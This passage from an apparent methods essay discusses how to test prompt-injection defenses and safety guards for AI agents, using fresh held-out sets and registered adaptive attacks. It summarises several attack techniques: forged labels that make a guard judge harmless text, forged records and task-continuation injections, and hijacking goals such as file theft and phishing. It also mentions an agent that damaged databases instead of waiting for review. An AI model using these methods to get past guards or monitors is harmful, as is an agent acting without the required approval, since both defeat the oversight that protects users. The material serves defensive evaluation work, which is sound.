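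In the worst case, n must grow in proportion to k to keep accuracy fixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) showed that a mechanism that answers the questions in a controlled way can reduce this to a power of log k, but the general methods that achieve this take an impractical amount of computing. According to *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023), n grows roughly as √k with efficient methods, and no efficient method can do better if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers generally assume they exist.

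### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known mechanism of this kind, the reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

For each question, Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training answer. Suppose a guard blocks 90% of the training attacks and 89% of the held-out ones. The developer gets back 90%, which she already knew, and learns only that the held-out rate is close to it. If the guard blocks 70% of the held-out attacks, Thresholdout returns 70% plus some noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

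The method works because the answers reveal very little about any individual case. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that replacing one held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. The coin-toss trick depends on small coincidences in individual cases, which the noise hides. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n².

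Their proof requires that the held-out cases are independent draws from the population, that each answer is an average of values between 0 and 1, and that the analyst has no other access to the data. A guard developer who reads the logs of failed cases violates the last condition.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose she wants 100 answers, all within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and sets the budget at one. With the constants in the theorem, she would need about 1.4 million cases. Such constants usually reflect the worst case, and Thresholdout may work well with far fewer. But someone with 120 handwritten scenarios has too few for the guarantee to apply, and would do better to write 120 more.

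*The Ladder* proposes a simpler method for competitions, in which the server publishes a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The error is then at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however entrants choose their submissions. The method suits what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, that researchers care only about whether they improved on the best result so far. A guard developer could have a colleague answer her questions by the same rule.

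### The ImageNet re-test

Researchers in image recognition broke these rules for years, and the damage was smaller than the theory allows. Thousands of papers compared models on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection process as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They ran a decade's worth of published models on both the old and new sets.

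Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while the much older AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Random sampling could explain only about one point. The models might also have adapted to the old test images through years of reuse, or the new images might be slightly harder despite all the care. Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If adaptation were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new images, since their designers had longer to tune. The researchers could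 also recover nearly the original accuracies by choosing only the easiest new images. They concluded that reuse was an unlikely explanation.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It compared the public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle, where the final ranking used data that the organizers scored only once.

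This is good evidence that ordinary reuse does far less harm than √(k / n) suggests, but I do not expect it to carry over fully to a mail guard. ImageNet has thousands of test images, so a trick that fits one of them gains almost nothing. A developer with 40 scenarios can write a rule for each failure and gain 2.5 points every time. Attackers also look for whatever the guard misses, while photographs do not adapt to the model. Even if the rankings hold, the absolute scores may be wrong. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its mail needs to know how many attacks get through, and an error of 11 points could change that decision.

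### A safety guard and attack families it had not seen

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how held-out families can reveal differences between defenses that look alike in development. A safety guard is a model that checks text before an application acts on it. Many guards receive a question and a document under plain-text labels. An attacker can leave a harmful request unchanged and add a forged question and a harmless document after it, using the same labels. The guard then tends to grade the harmless document instead. In a registered test on 75 requests from a range that no exploratory run had used, this attack got all 75 past the guard, while an instruction to disregard the text above got none past it.

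Kanwat then tried to repair the guard. One defense surrounds the document with special boundary tokens, which outside text cannot reproduce. Another trains the guard to rate the whole text as at least as harmful as its most harmful part. Kanwat excluded entire groups of attacks from training, such as attacks with labels in JSON (a data format), in languages other than English and Spanish, or with three or more forged pairs. Kanwat also set aside half of the harmless documents and half of the forged questions for the test.

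| Defense | Attacks that succeed, families used in training | Attacks that succeed, held-out families with new documents and questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Boundary tokens without training | 90.7% | 76.8% |
| Detector with a fixed list of labels | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| Training | 1.0–1.8% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 1.2% | 0.9% |

In the middle column, the simple detector beats the trained guard. It lets through 23.2% of attacks from the held-out families, all of them from two families with non-English labels. Attacks with Spanish labels get past it 97.2% of the time, and attacks with Chinese labels 88.4%. Adding these labels to the detector's list would catch both families, but the detector would again have a perfect score only on labels already listed, and its performance on other attacks would still be unknown.

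Kanwat predicted that at least 50% of held-out attacks would still succeed with boundary tokens alone, and that adding training would reduce this to 10% or less. Both predictions held: 76.8% of attacks succeeded with boundary tokens alone and 0.9% with training added. The first guard had no training in using the boundary, so the comparison shows the effect of training, not the advantage of one training recipe over another. The 0.9% result comes from a single training run.

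Kanwat discloses that the new documents and questions were added to the test only after a first round of test results had been seen. The figures in the last column are therefore not fully confirmatory. The earlier version, with one fixed document and question per family, gave nearly the same results on held-out families, 85.4% and 1.0%, so the late change probably did not create the effect.

The test set also had no new positions for the forged text, which came after the request in every attack. The held-out families therefore supported a claim about new labels and languages, but not about new positions. When Kanwat let a search program look for weaknesses using the guard's score, the program got past the trained guard on 47 of 50 requests, and in 34 of those cases the best attack put the forged text first.

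### An attack that worked only in development

Held-out tasks can also show that an experiment tests less than its author planned. In another single-author preprint, Liu used AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat service, to compare ways of controlling what an agent may do with its tools. Liu selected 8 tasks for development and 24 for the test using a fixed order based on hashes.

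Liu used the development tasks to compare four families of attack on an agent without access controls, then applied a registered rule to pick the two that did the most damage. One, source-document substitution, replaces a record that the agent reads, such as a bill, with the attacker's version. The other, task-context continuation, presents the attacker's goal as an unfinished step of the user's task. Liu froze the selection before the first test request.

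Source-document substitution caused most of the successful attacks in development, but it worked on only two of the eight tasks, one about paying a bill and another about summarizing an article. It caused none on the 24 test tasks, probably because a forged bill matters only if the user wants the agent to pay one. With so few development tasks, two suitable ones can make an attack look generally powerful.

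Since this attack failed even without access controls, the test could not show whether the controls stop it. Liu acknowledges this and doesn't count the zeros as protection. The other attack, task-context continuation, reached the attacker's goal in 4 of 17 sessions on DeepSeek's model without controls. Under the two access controls Liu compared, the model made ten calls toward such goals, and the controls blocked all ten. OpenAI's model read the attack text in 141 of 144 sessions and never acted on it, so its results also provide no evidence about the controls.

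If Liu had reported only the eight development tasks, readers would have thought source-document substitution was the main threat. Liu drew 24 new tasks for a follow-up with adaptive attacks instead of reusing the first 24.

### Fresh data for every round

*HydroJEV* shows how retiring a used test set can protect a team. It presents two designs that combine a fast AI screen with other checks. The simpler design accepts the screen's verdict whenever it classifies an alarm as harmless, and uses handwritten rules to decide the rest. The stricter design accepts a harmless verdict only if the rules agree, and sends everything else to a slower language model.

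Both combinations looked good on the sets from the second and third rounds, which had been used for design and a first check. On those sets, the simpler combination beat the rules alone by 0.047 and the screen alone by 0.049. The fourth round used 400 new alarms generated after the design was frozen, half of them from a family of events built to resemble the wrong cause. On these alarms, the simpler combination scored 0.001 below the rules alone and 0.035 below the screen alone. In one of the new sets, the screen called 13 of 50 burst pipes harmless, and the simpler combination had no way to overrule it.

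The stricter combination still scored 0.011 and 0.016 higher than the reviewing model alone, and it reduced the alarms that model had to review by 35% and 38%. It also stayed within the registered margin on all four test sets when applied unchanged to two other simulated water networks.

If the team had kept using its old sets, it would have reported both combinations as successes. The team used eight sets for the original network and four for the other two, which is practical when a simulator produces the cases. All the data are simulated, so none of the rounds tested whether the screen works on a real network.

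### How held-out cases leak

A test set can lose its value before anyone uses it if information about it reaches the system or its developer. This is called leakage, or contamination when the test cases end up in a model's training data.

Language models learn from text scraped from the internet, including published tests. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that they found detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets in every major model they tried. In a security test, this could make a model look safer than it is, because it may resist a famous attack text that was in its training data but fail against a new one. Liu held 24 AgentDojo tasks out of development, but AgentDojo has been public since 2024, and nobody outside the companies that built the models can tell whether they were trained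 on it.

*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that only 58 of 177 software engineering papers that used language models discussed contamination, though the share rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists data leakage among the most common faults in research on language models and security. Leakage was present in more than 20% of the papers and probably present, though without explicit proof, in more than another 20%. A common remedy for contamination is to test only on material newer than the model's training data.

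Training and test data can also overlap less obviously, through shared templates. To check for false alarms, Kanwat tested a guard on harmless texts with label-like structure, such as forms and chat logs. Kanwat generated the training and test texts from the same nine templates and notes that the result therefore covers only new content in familiar templates. The overlap was worse in the first round of runs, where 380 of the 500 test texts could also appear in training. One version of the guard flagged none of the 500, but with that much overlap, this is weak evidence that it would avoid false alarms on unseen texts.

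Test cases can also contain accidental clues to the correct answer. Sculley and colleagues describe a competition to find artificial alien signals in radio telescope data. The organizers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so competitors could read the answer from the timestamps. The artificial signals also had a different numerical precision from the background. The mail guard's developer would have the same problem if a script created all her attack messages on one afternoon, because a guard could then pass the test by checking the date.

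What people know and say can also compromise a held-out test, even if no one shares a file. The colleague who writes the new attacks has probably read the same papers as the developer, so both may overlook the same ideas. If he has heard how the guard works, his attacks may be unusually easy or hard for it. A remark such as "it still fails on invitations" reveals part of the test to the developer. He should work from the threat model alone and say nothing about individual cases until the test is over.

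### Private sets and outside checks

Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Under this rule, the mail guard's 120 scenarios count as leaked after a single run on a hosted model. The rule seems too strict for one confirmatory run, since the frozen guard cannot change during the run, but it is sensible for testing the next version.

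Sculley and colleagues' rule makes it hard for others to repeat a test, but they would give up exact reproducibility to keep the test cases new. They want to replace fixed public benchmarks with repeatable procedures for producing new tasks, and they consider competitions the best source. All of them worked at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their examples support their concern about leaks.

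However, outsiders can't check a private test set for flaws. It may contain duplicates or attacks that could never reach a real inbox, or it may use a grader like the one that labeled 58 authorized tasks as hijacks. Outsiders also can't check whether the author really opened the set only once.

For a single study, the developer can mostly resolve the conflict through timing. She can post a hash of the 120 scenarios before the test, run the frozen guard, and then publish everything. This lets outsiders check each case, and she loses little because she was going to retire the set anyway.

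An evaluator who wants to compare this year's models with next year's on the same cases cannot publish those cases in between. She could instead let outside auditors examine a random sample and then retire the cases in that sample. If 20 of her 200 cases were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain at least one faulty case about 89% of the time.

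## Testing a defense against attackers who adapt to it

However carefully an evaluator protects a private test set, she finishes writing it before she sees how the defense responds, while a real attacker can keep writing new attacks afterward. Suppose the frozen mail guard stops 117 of the 120 attacks that the developer's colleague wrote. This confirmatory test supports the claim that about 2.5% of such attacks get through when an outsider sends one message blindly. But an attacker who notices that a message worked will send more like it. If the three successful attacks have something in common, he may soon succeed far more often, even though the test was sound.

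Let s(a, g) be the chance that attack a succeeds against guard g. A held-out test estimates the average of s(a, g) over a population of attacks that does not depend on g. An adaptive attacker instead looks for an attack that makes s(a, g) large for that particular g. Adding scenarios to the held-out set makes the estimate of the average more precise but brings it no closer to the maximum of s(a, g).

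### Twelve defenses, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers followed the original evaluations where they could, but replaced the attacks with ones developed through automated search, attacker models that learn from feedback, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

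Two defenses that only change the agent's prompt let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four detectors screen text much as the mail guard does. Three of them failed against more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

The researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely exploited the scoring. They warn against using the percentages to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks differed. For each defense, they chose the attack they expected to work best, and they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so the rates describe a strong attacker rather than a typical one. Still, one successful attack is enough to prove that a defense can fail, and successful attacks were not rare.

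In 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses of AI agents and bypassed all of them, according to Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. A decade earlier, variants of simple, known attacks had also repeatedly broken published defenses in image recognition.

### The CAISI exercise

An attack can overfit the tasks it was developed on, just as a guard can. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this by scoring its attacks on held-out tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo's own tests, this model was among the most resistant to prompt injection.

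CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding attacker goals with more serious consequences. The new goals were to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send a stranger all of the user's cloud files, or send phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions for all three goals.

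Attackers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace, AgentDojo's simulated office. They scored the attacks on other, held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. If CAISI picked these two by their scores on the held-out tasks, luck may have inflated both figures slightly, but it could not explain the 70-percentage-point gap.

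The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and chat service, which the attackers had not used to develop them, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting an agent works in. The 11% estimate was correct for the older attacks, but a company that relied on it would have badly misjudged its risk.

CAISI also measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Across five attacker goals, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion (0.43^25). Some attacks must therefore have had a much lower chance of success than others, so the average alone is not enough to calculate the effect of repetition.

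The five goals also differed in severity, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI points out that it still deserves attention because it would do so much damage.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks in 2026

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker to make such tests cheaper. A language model proposes six new injections for each target, one after another. It is told only how many user requests each one hijacked, and has no access to the agent's reasoning or the defense. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. The table gives some of their results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

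| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Agent completes its task when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter (model that removes instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent (rules for tool calls) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL (rules for tool calls and data) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

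PIGuard looks better than ProtectAI against the fixed attack but does worse against the adaptive attacker. A buyer who compared them only on fixed attacks would choose the detector that lets through more adapted attacks.

When no defense was in place, the adaptive attacker did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to submit a new injection even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk.

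The results also depend on the model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without any defense, so any defense tested on that model would look good against that attack. Under adaptive attack, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 0.8% on Haiku and from 0% to 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals and draw conclusions only from large differences. Some of these researchers also developed ROPE, one of the ten defenses, which did well.

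A published gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can partly reflect which cases each was tested on. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack against each defense with the most successful adaptive one. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. This selection may explain part of the difference. They could have separated its effect from that of adaptation by also reporting the fixed attacks' success rate on the same 40 cases.

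A high average success rate for adaptive attacks can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that use websites, attacking them with pop-ups that lead the agent to a page or file controlled by the attacker. For one type of agent, adapted attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average across 11 defenses, but the fixed attacks already averaged 81% because most of the defenses hardly worked.

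Adaptation mattered most for a detector called SnapGuard, raising attack success from 15.9% to 80.6%. SnapGuard had stopped most of the fixed attacks because of an incidental visual feature of the test pages. Testing it on more fixed pages of the same design would have confirmed the good result.

### Rules outside the model

The protection offered by Progent and CaMeL barely weakened in Ma and colleagues' tests. Both check the agent's actions with ordinary software outside the model. Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and blocks all others. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from so that, for example, text from a stranger cannot determine who receives a payment. An attacker who persuades the model still has to get past these rules. Nasr and colleagues did not test any defenses of this kind.

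Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, averaged over three AgentDojo environments and three repetitions. They then wrote an attack aimed at the language model that Progent uses to update its rules. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

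This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The researchers wrote a single attack by hand, and they suspect that the changes meant to mislead Progent also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. The low success rate could therefore be due to a weak attack instead of a strong defense. In one of the three environments, no attack succeeded even without Progent. Leaving that environment out gives averages of about 39%, 6% and 4%. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They work for a company building security products on the same principle.

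The rules can also make an agent less useful. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% without a defense. An agent that does less may also give attackers fewer opportunities, so some of CaMeL's protection could come from the agent completing fewer tasks.

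### How to register an adaptive test

An adaptive test can be confirmatory even though nobody knows the attacks in advance, because the tester fixes the procedure the attackers will use to find them. The following plan for the mail guard is a hypothetical example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker with the knowledge, access and budget below succeeds in fewer than 20% of new scenarios. |
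| Attackers | Two people who had no part in building the guard. They earn a bonus for every scoring scenario in which their attack succeeds. |
| Knowledge | A full description of the guard, including its prompts and rules. |
| Access | A test copy of the agent. The attackers see its replies and actions but not the model's weights. |
| Budget | 40 working hours and 2,000 runs. |
| Stopping rule | The search ends when either limit is reached, or earlier if the attackers choose. |
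| Development tasks | 20 scenarios, which the attackers may use freely. |
| Submission | One attack, with a script that adapts it to each scenario. The attackers freeze both before anyone opens the scoring tasks. |
| Scoring tasks | 60 other scenarios, each run once. |
| Endpoint | The mail server's log shows the forbidden action by the end of the run. |
| Check on the attackers | They first attack the agent with the guard off, with a separate budget of the same size. If that attack succeeds in fewer than 30 of the 60 scenarios, the test is inconclusive. |
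| Decision rule | Up to 6 successes support the claim, and 12 or more defeat it. Any other result is inconclusive. |

If the submitted attack had a true success rate of 20% and the scenarios were independent, it would succeed in 6 or fewer of the 60 scenarios only about 3% of the time.

The entries for knowledge and access determine which attackers the result covers. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the output. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice in Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models. The attacker in these tests may know roughly what the user will ask but not the private data he wants to steal. He therefore optimizes his attack on invented conversations and data, and the testers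 evaluate it on data he has not seen.

A test needs a fixed limit on the attacker's search because a longer search usually finds more successful attacks. When Ma and colleagues varied the number of injections their attacker could propose, its success rate against PIGuard rose from 26.0% with two to 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. Without a limit, a developer could stop the search while the defense's results still looked good, and an ambitious attacker could continue until an attack worked.

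The stopping rule can also distort the result. If attackers stop at their first success and report that run, the extra tries inflate the success rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore separated the search from the measurement. Their attacker had at most ten evaluations per page and stopped at the first success. If it never succeeded, a fixed rule selected the page that had come closest. They then tested the selected page in three new runs and reported only those.

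Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on the same page, which fits the case of an attacker who targets one known website. An attacker trying to get past the mail guard does not know what will be in the user's inbox, so the attack has to work in scenarios the attacker has not seen. Researchers who register an adaptive test should state which of these situations it represents.

It helps to have people other than the developer attack a defense. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defense first, because they know its weak points best, and then to make it easy for others to attack. A developer who runs only her own attacks has a reason to stop early, and readers cannot tell whether she tried hard. The check with the guard off confirms that the attackers can at least hijack the unprotected agent.

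The 60 scoring scenarios measure how reliably one submitted attack works, but not how much attackers differ, since only one team took part. If several teams worked independently, the developer could apply the decision rule to the most successful submission, which would be a harder test.

If the developer repairs the guard using the attacks that succeeded, the repaired guard needs to be tested with a new search for attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on their own attack pages. Attack success against one type of agent fell from 87% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 77%. The 87% came from fixed attacks, so the drop is not evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who adapted to it again.

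### Zero successes in 15,000 attacks

An adaptive attacker may fail to break a defense. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's standing instructions. An automated attacker sent the chatbot ten messages per round and built on the most successful ones in the next. All the defenses that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually leaked them, as did one that screened incoming messages. The only defense that held was an output filter, a simple program that blocks any response containing text from the standing instructions. The researchers tested the filter alone and combined with the other defenses, and they report no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

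The total is unclear, because they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. The attempts were also not independent. Each round built on the previous one, so thousands of messages may have been variations on a few ideas that did not work. Zero successes in 15,000 independent attempts would imply with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds in fewer than about 0.02% of attempts, but that bound does not apply here.

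The attacker also improved over time, so its success rate was not constant. Two of the other defenses first leaked most or all of the secrets in rounds 247 and 277, after long periods with only minor leaks or none. Someone who stopped after 200 rounds would have counted 2,000 attacks without a serious leak and might have concluded that such leaks were extremely rare.

A run of 500 rounds is therefore a better unit of analysis than a single message. If six independent runs produce no leak, the chance that another run would produce one could still be as high as 39%, at the same level of confidence. With three runs, the upper limit is 63%.

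The endpoint causes a further problem. Deep and colleagues counted a response as a leak if a program found in it a secret, the chatbot's name or a long phrase from the instructions. The filter looked for the same kind of match before the response went out, so it would have blocked almost anything the scoring program could have counted as a leak. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in encoded or reworded form, both the filter and the scoring program would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

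They could have avoided the problem by asking the attacker to name the secrets at the end of each run and counting the correct answers. This measure would detect a leak no matter how the attacker got the information.

The combined defense was also a weak test of the filter because the other layers left it very little to stop. When Deep and colleagues removed the filter and kept the other layers, only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and none of these leaks included a complete secret.

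The result does support the narrower claim that the filter reliably blocks literal copies of the secrets. But that follows almost directly from how the filter works, and a programmer could confirm it by reading the code and running a few tests. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the study recommends the company's product.

### Objections to adaptive tests

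Ma and colleagues object that people took part in Nasr and colleagues' attacks, which makes the tests hard to repeat or run at scale. This matters less when an attack succeeds, because anyone with a copy of the frozen defense can run the attack again. A failure to find an attack is harder to check, because another team would have to repeat the whole search, and if that team found an attack, it might simply be more skilled.

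Researchers can repeat a search for attacks if it uses an automated attacker with published code and a fixed budget. Ma and colleagues released their attacker, together with a library of the injections it had found. Once developers have used the library to improve their defenses, testing them again would require a new search for injections.

The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. But hundreds of people took part, so the humans probably also had more tries. Ma and colleagues gave several automated attackers the same number of tries against PIGuard. Their own attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the best of four earlier attackers.

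An attack success rate from an adaptive test therefore depends on both the defense and the attacker. To compare two guards, a tester should give the same attackers the same budget for each, and have half of them start with one guard and half with the other, because they will learn as they go. A good result also becomes less informative over time. Ma and colleagues expect their attacker to improve as the language model behind it improves, so a guard that passed this year would need another test against next year's attackers.

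Finally, an adaptive test may assume more access than real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A company deciding whether to use one may care about both. Shi and colleagues point out that they test the Gemini model directly, while the products built on it have further safeguards.

Knowing more about a defense seems to help attackers against some defenses more than others. Nasr and colleagues broke the MELON defense 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think the attacker focused too much on evading the detector, so its attacks became less persuasive to the agent.

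Attackers can also get around a lack of access. Zhang and colleagues developed attacks against one model and used them, without further search, on agents running on two others. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%, depending on the model and the type of agent. A developer who wants to rely on secrecy should therefore test whether it helps, for example by registering two attackers, one with a full description of the guard and one who learns only whether each attack succeeded.

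Many real attackers will not adapt and will just copy messages that have worked elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against them. The 120 fixed scenarios are a suitable test of that protection, provided the developer limits her claim to attackers who do not respond to the guard, and they take much less effort to run than an adaptive test.

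## Repeated runs on real models

The same attack on an agent may fail in one run and succeed in the next, so testers have to decide how many times to repeat each case. They also have to decide which parts of the test need a real model, since ordinary software can check many defenses without one.

### What a script can check

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes software that sits between an agent and the resources it uses and checks each action against permissions the agent cannot change. Zhang first tested it without a model, using fixed scripts that requested both permitted and forbidden actions across 33 tasks. All 119 actions that took effect were authorized, and the software blocked no permitted actions. When the same scripts ran through a simple wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 actions that took effect were unauthorized. Removing only the barrier between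 different agents' memory areas let two unauthorized actions through.

These tests involve no randomness, so running the scripts again would give the same result unless the software had changed. Zero failures in 119 shows that the permission checks work for the actions Zhang listed, but it does not estimate a failure rate.

A script cannot show whether a model would attempt a forbidden action, or whether it could still finish its work after the software blocked one. Zhang therefore added 42 runs with a real model. Twelve covered four kinds of work, with three runs each. In one kind, the agent had to issue exactly one partial refund in a customer portal where a message contained an injected instruction. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task.

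Zhang scores safety and usefulness separately. If the model requests a forbidden action and the software blocks it, the run counts as safe but may still fail on usefulness. The other 30 runs compared two ways of presenting tools to the model. All 30 reached the right final state, but four missed some other requirement, such as ending the session properly.

A script could use the mail agent's tools to try to forward the security code and check that the mail server refuses, but only runs on a real model can show how often the hidden text causes the model to attempt this.

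### Zeros without an attack

Even with a real model, zero successful attacks don't show that a defense works if the attack also fails without it, as Liu's forged records did. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that has to upload a status report. Hidden text contains instructions to do something harmful, such as including a secret in the upload or changing a protected file. Singh and Srinivasa ran seven attack tasks and four ordinary tasks twice under each of five configurations.

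| Configuration | Attack runs with harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Guard that checks each tool call | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Sandbox that blocks the network | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Guard and sandbox, with approved uploads sent from outside the sandbox | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with a check for lines that contain secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 |

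Half of the attack runs caused no harm even without controls. The sandbox's result of zero harm is therefore weak evidence in those scenarios, and Singh and Srinivasa did not count it as prevention. In a separate comparison of two existing products, the attack on a protected file never worked, even under the permissive settings, so they disregarded the zeros for that attack.

No secrets leaked in the sandbox's runs, but the sandbox also stopped the agent from uploading legitimate reports. Sending approved uploads from outside the sandbox fixed this but let the secret leak again. The last configuration appeared to solve both problems, but in a larger set of 300 runs it leaked a secret in 2 of 36 attack runs. The agent had sent the secret value without the label that preceded it in the file, so the check did not recognize the line. Both leaks came from the same scenario, so they count as one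 weakness rather than two independent failures.

Missing outcomes can make a finding of zero harm look stronger than it is. In an 80-run follow-up, a guard used a language model as judge, and the judge returned an error in 12 runs. Singh and Srinivasa left these runs unscored and calculated the worst case, in which all 12 were harmful. With the guard and sandbox together and no outside uploads, they saw no harm in the 9 scored attack runs, but another 3 were unscored, so the true count could be as high as 3 of 12. A later replay suggested that the judge had used up its output limit on reasoning before it gave a verdict. With a higher limit, it returned a verdict on all 18 inputs.

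### How many runs a rare failure takes

In the single-author preprint *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents write access to simulated business databases and recorded what they damaged. On one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs (15.6%) on this task.

If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in k runs is

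(1 − p)^k.

At a failure rate of 15.6%, a single run will show no failure 84% of the time, and four runs in a row will show none 51% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs k runs, where (1 − p)^k is at most 0.05 and p is the failure rate. That means 18 runs at a failure rate of 15.6% (0.844^18 ≈ 0.047), 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%.

Khurdi's 95% interval for the 15.6% estimate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 55. A tester who plans for 18 may easily do too few.

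The same formula gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible. After n independent runs without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

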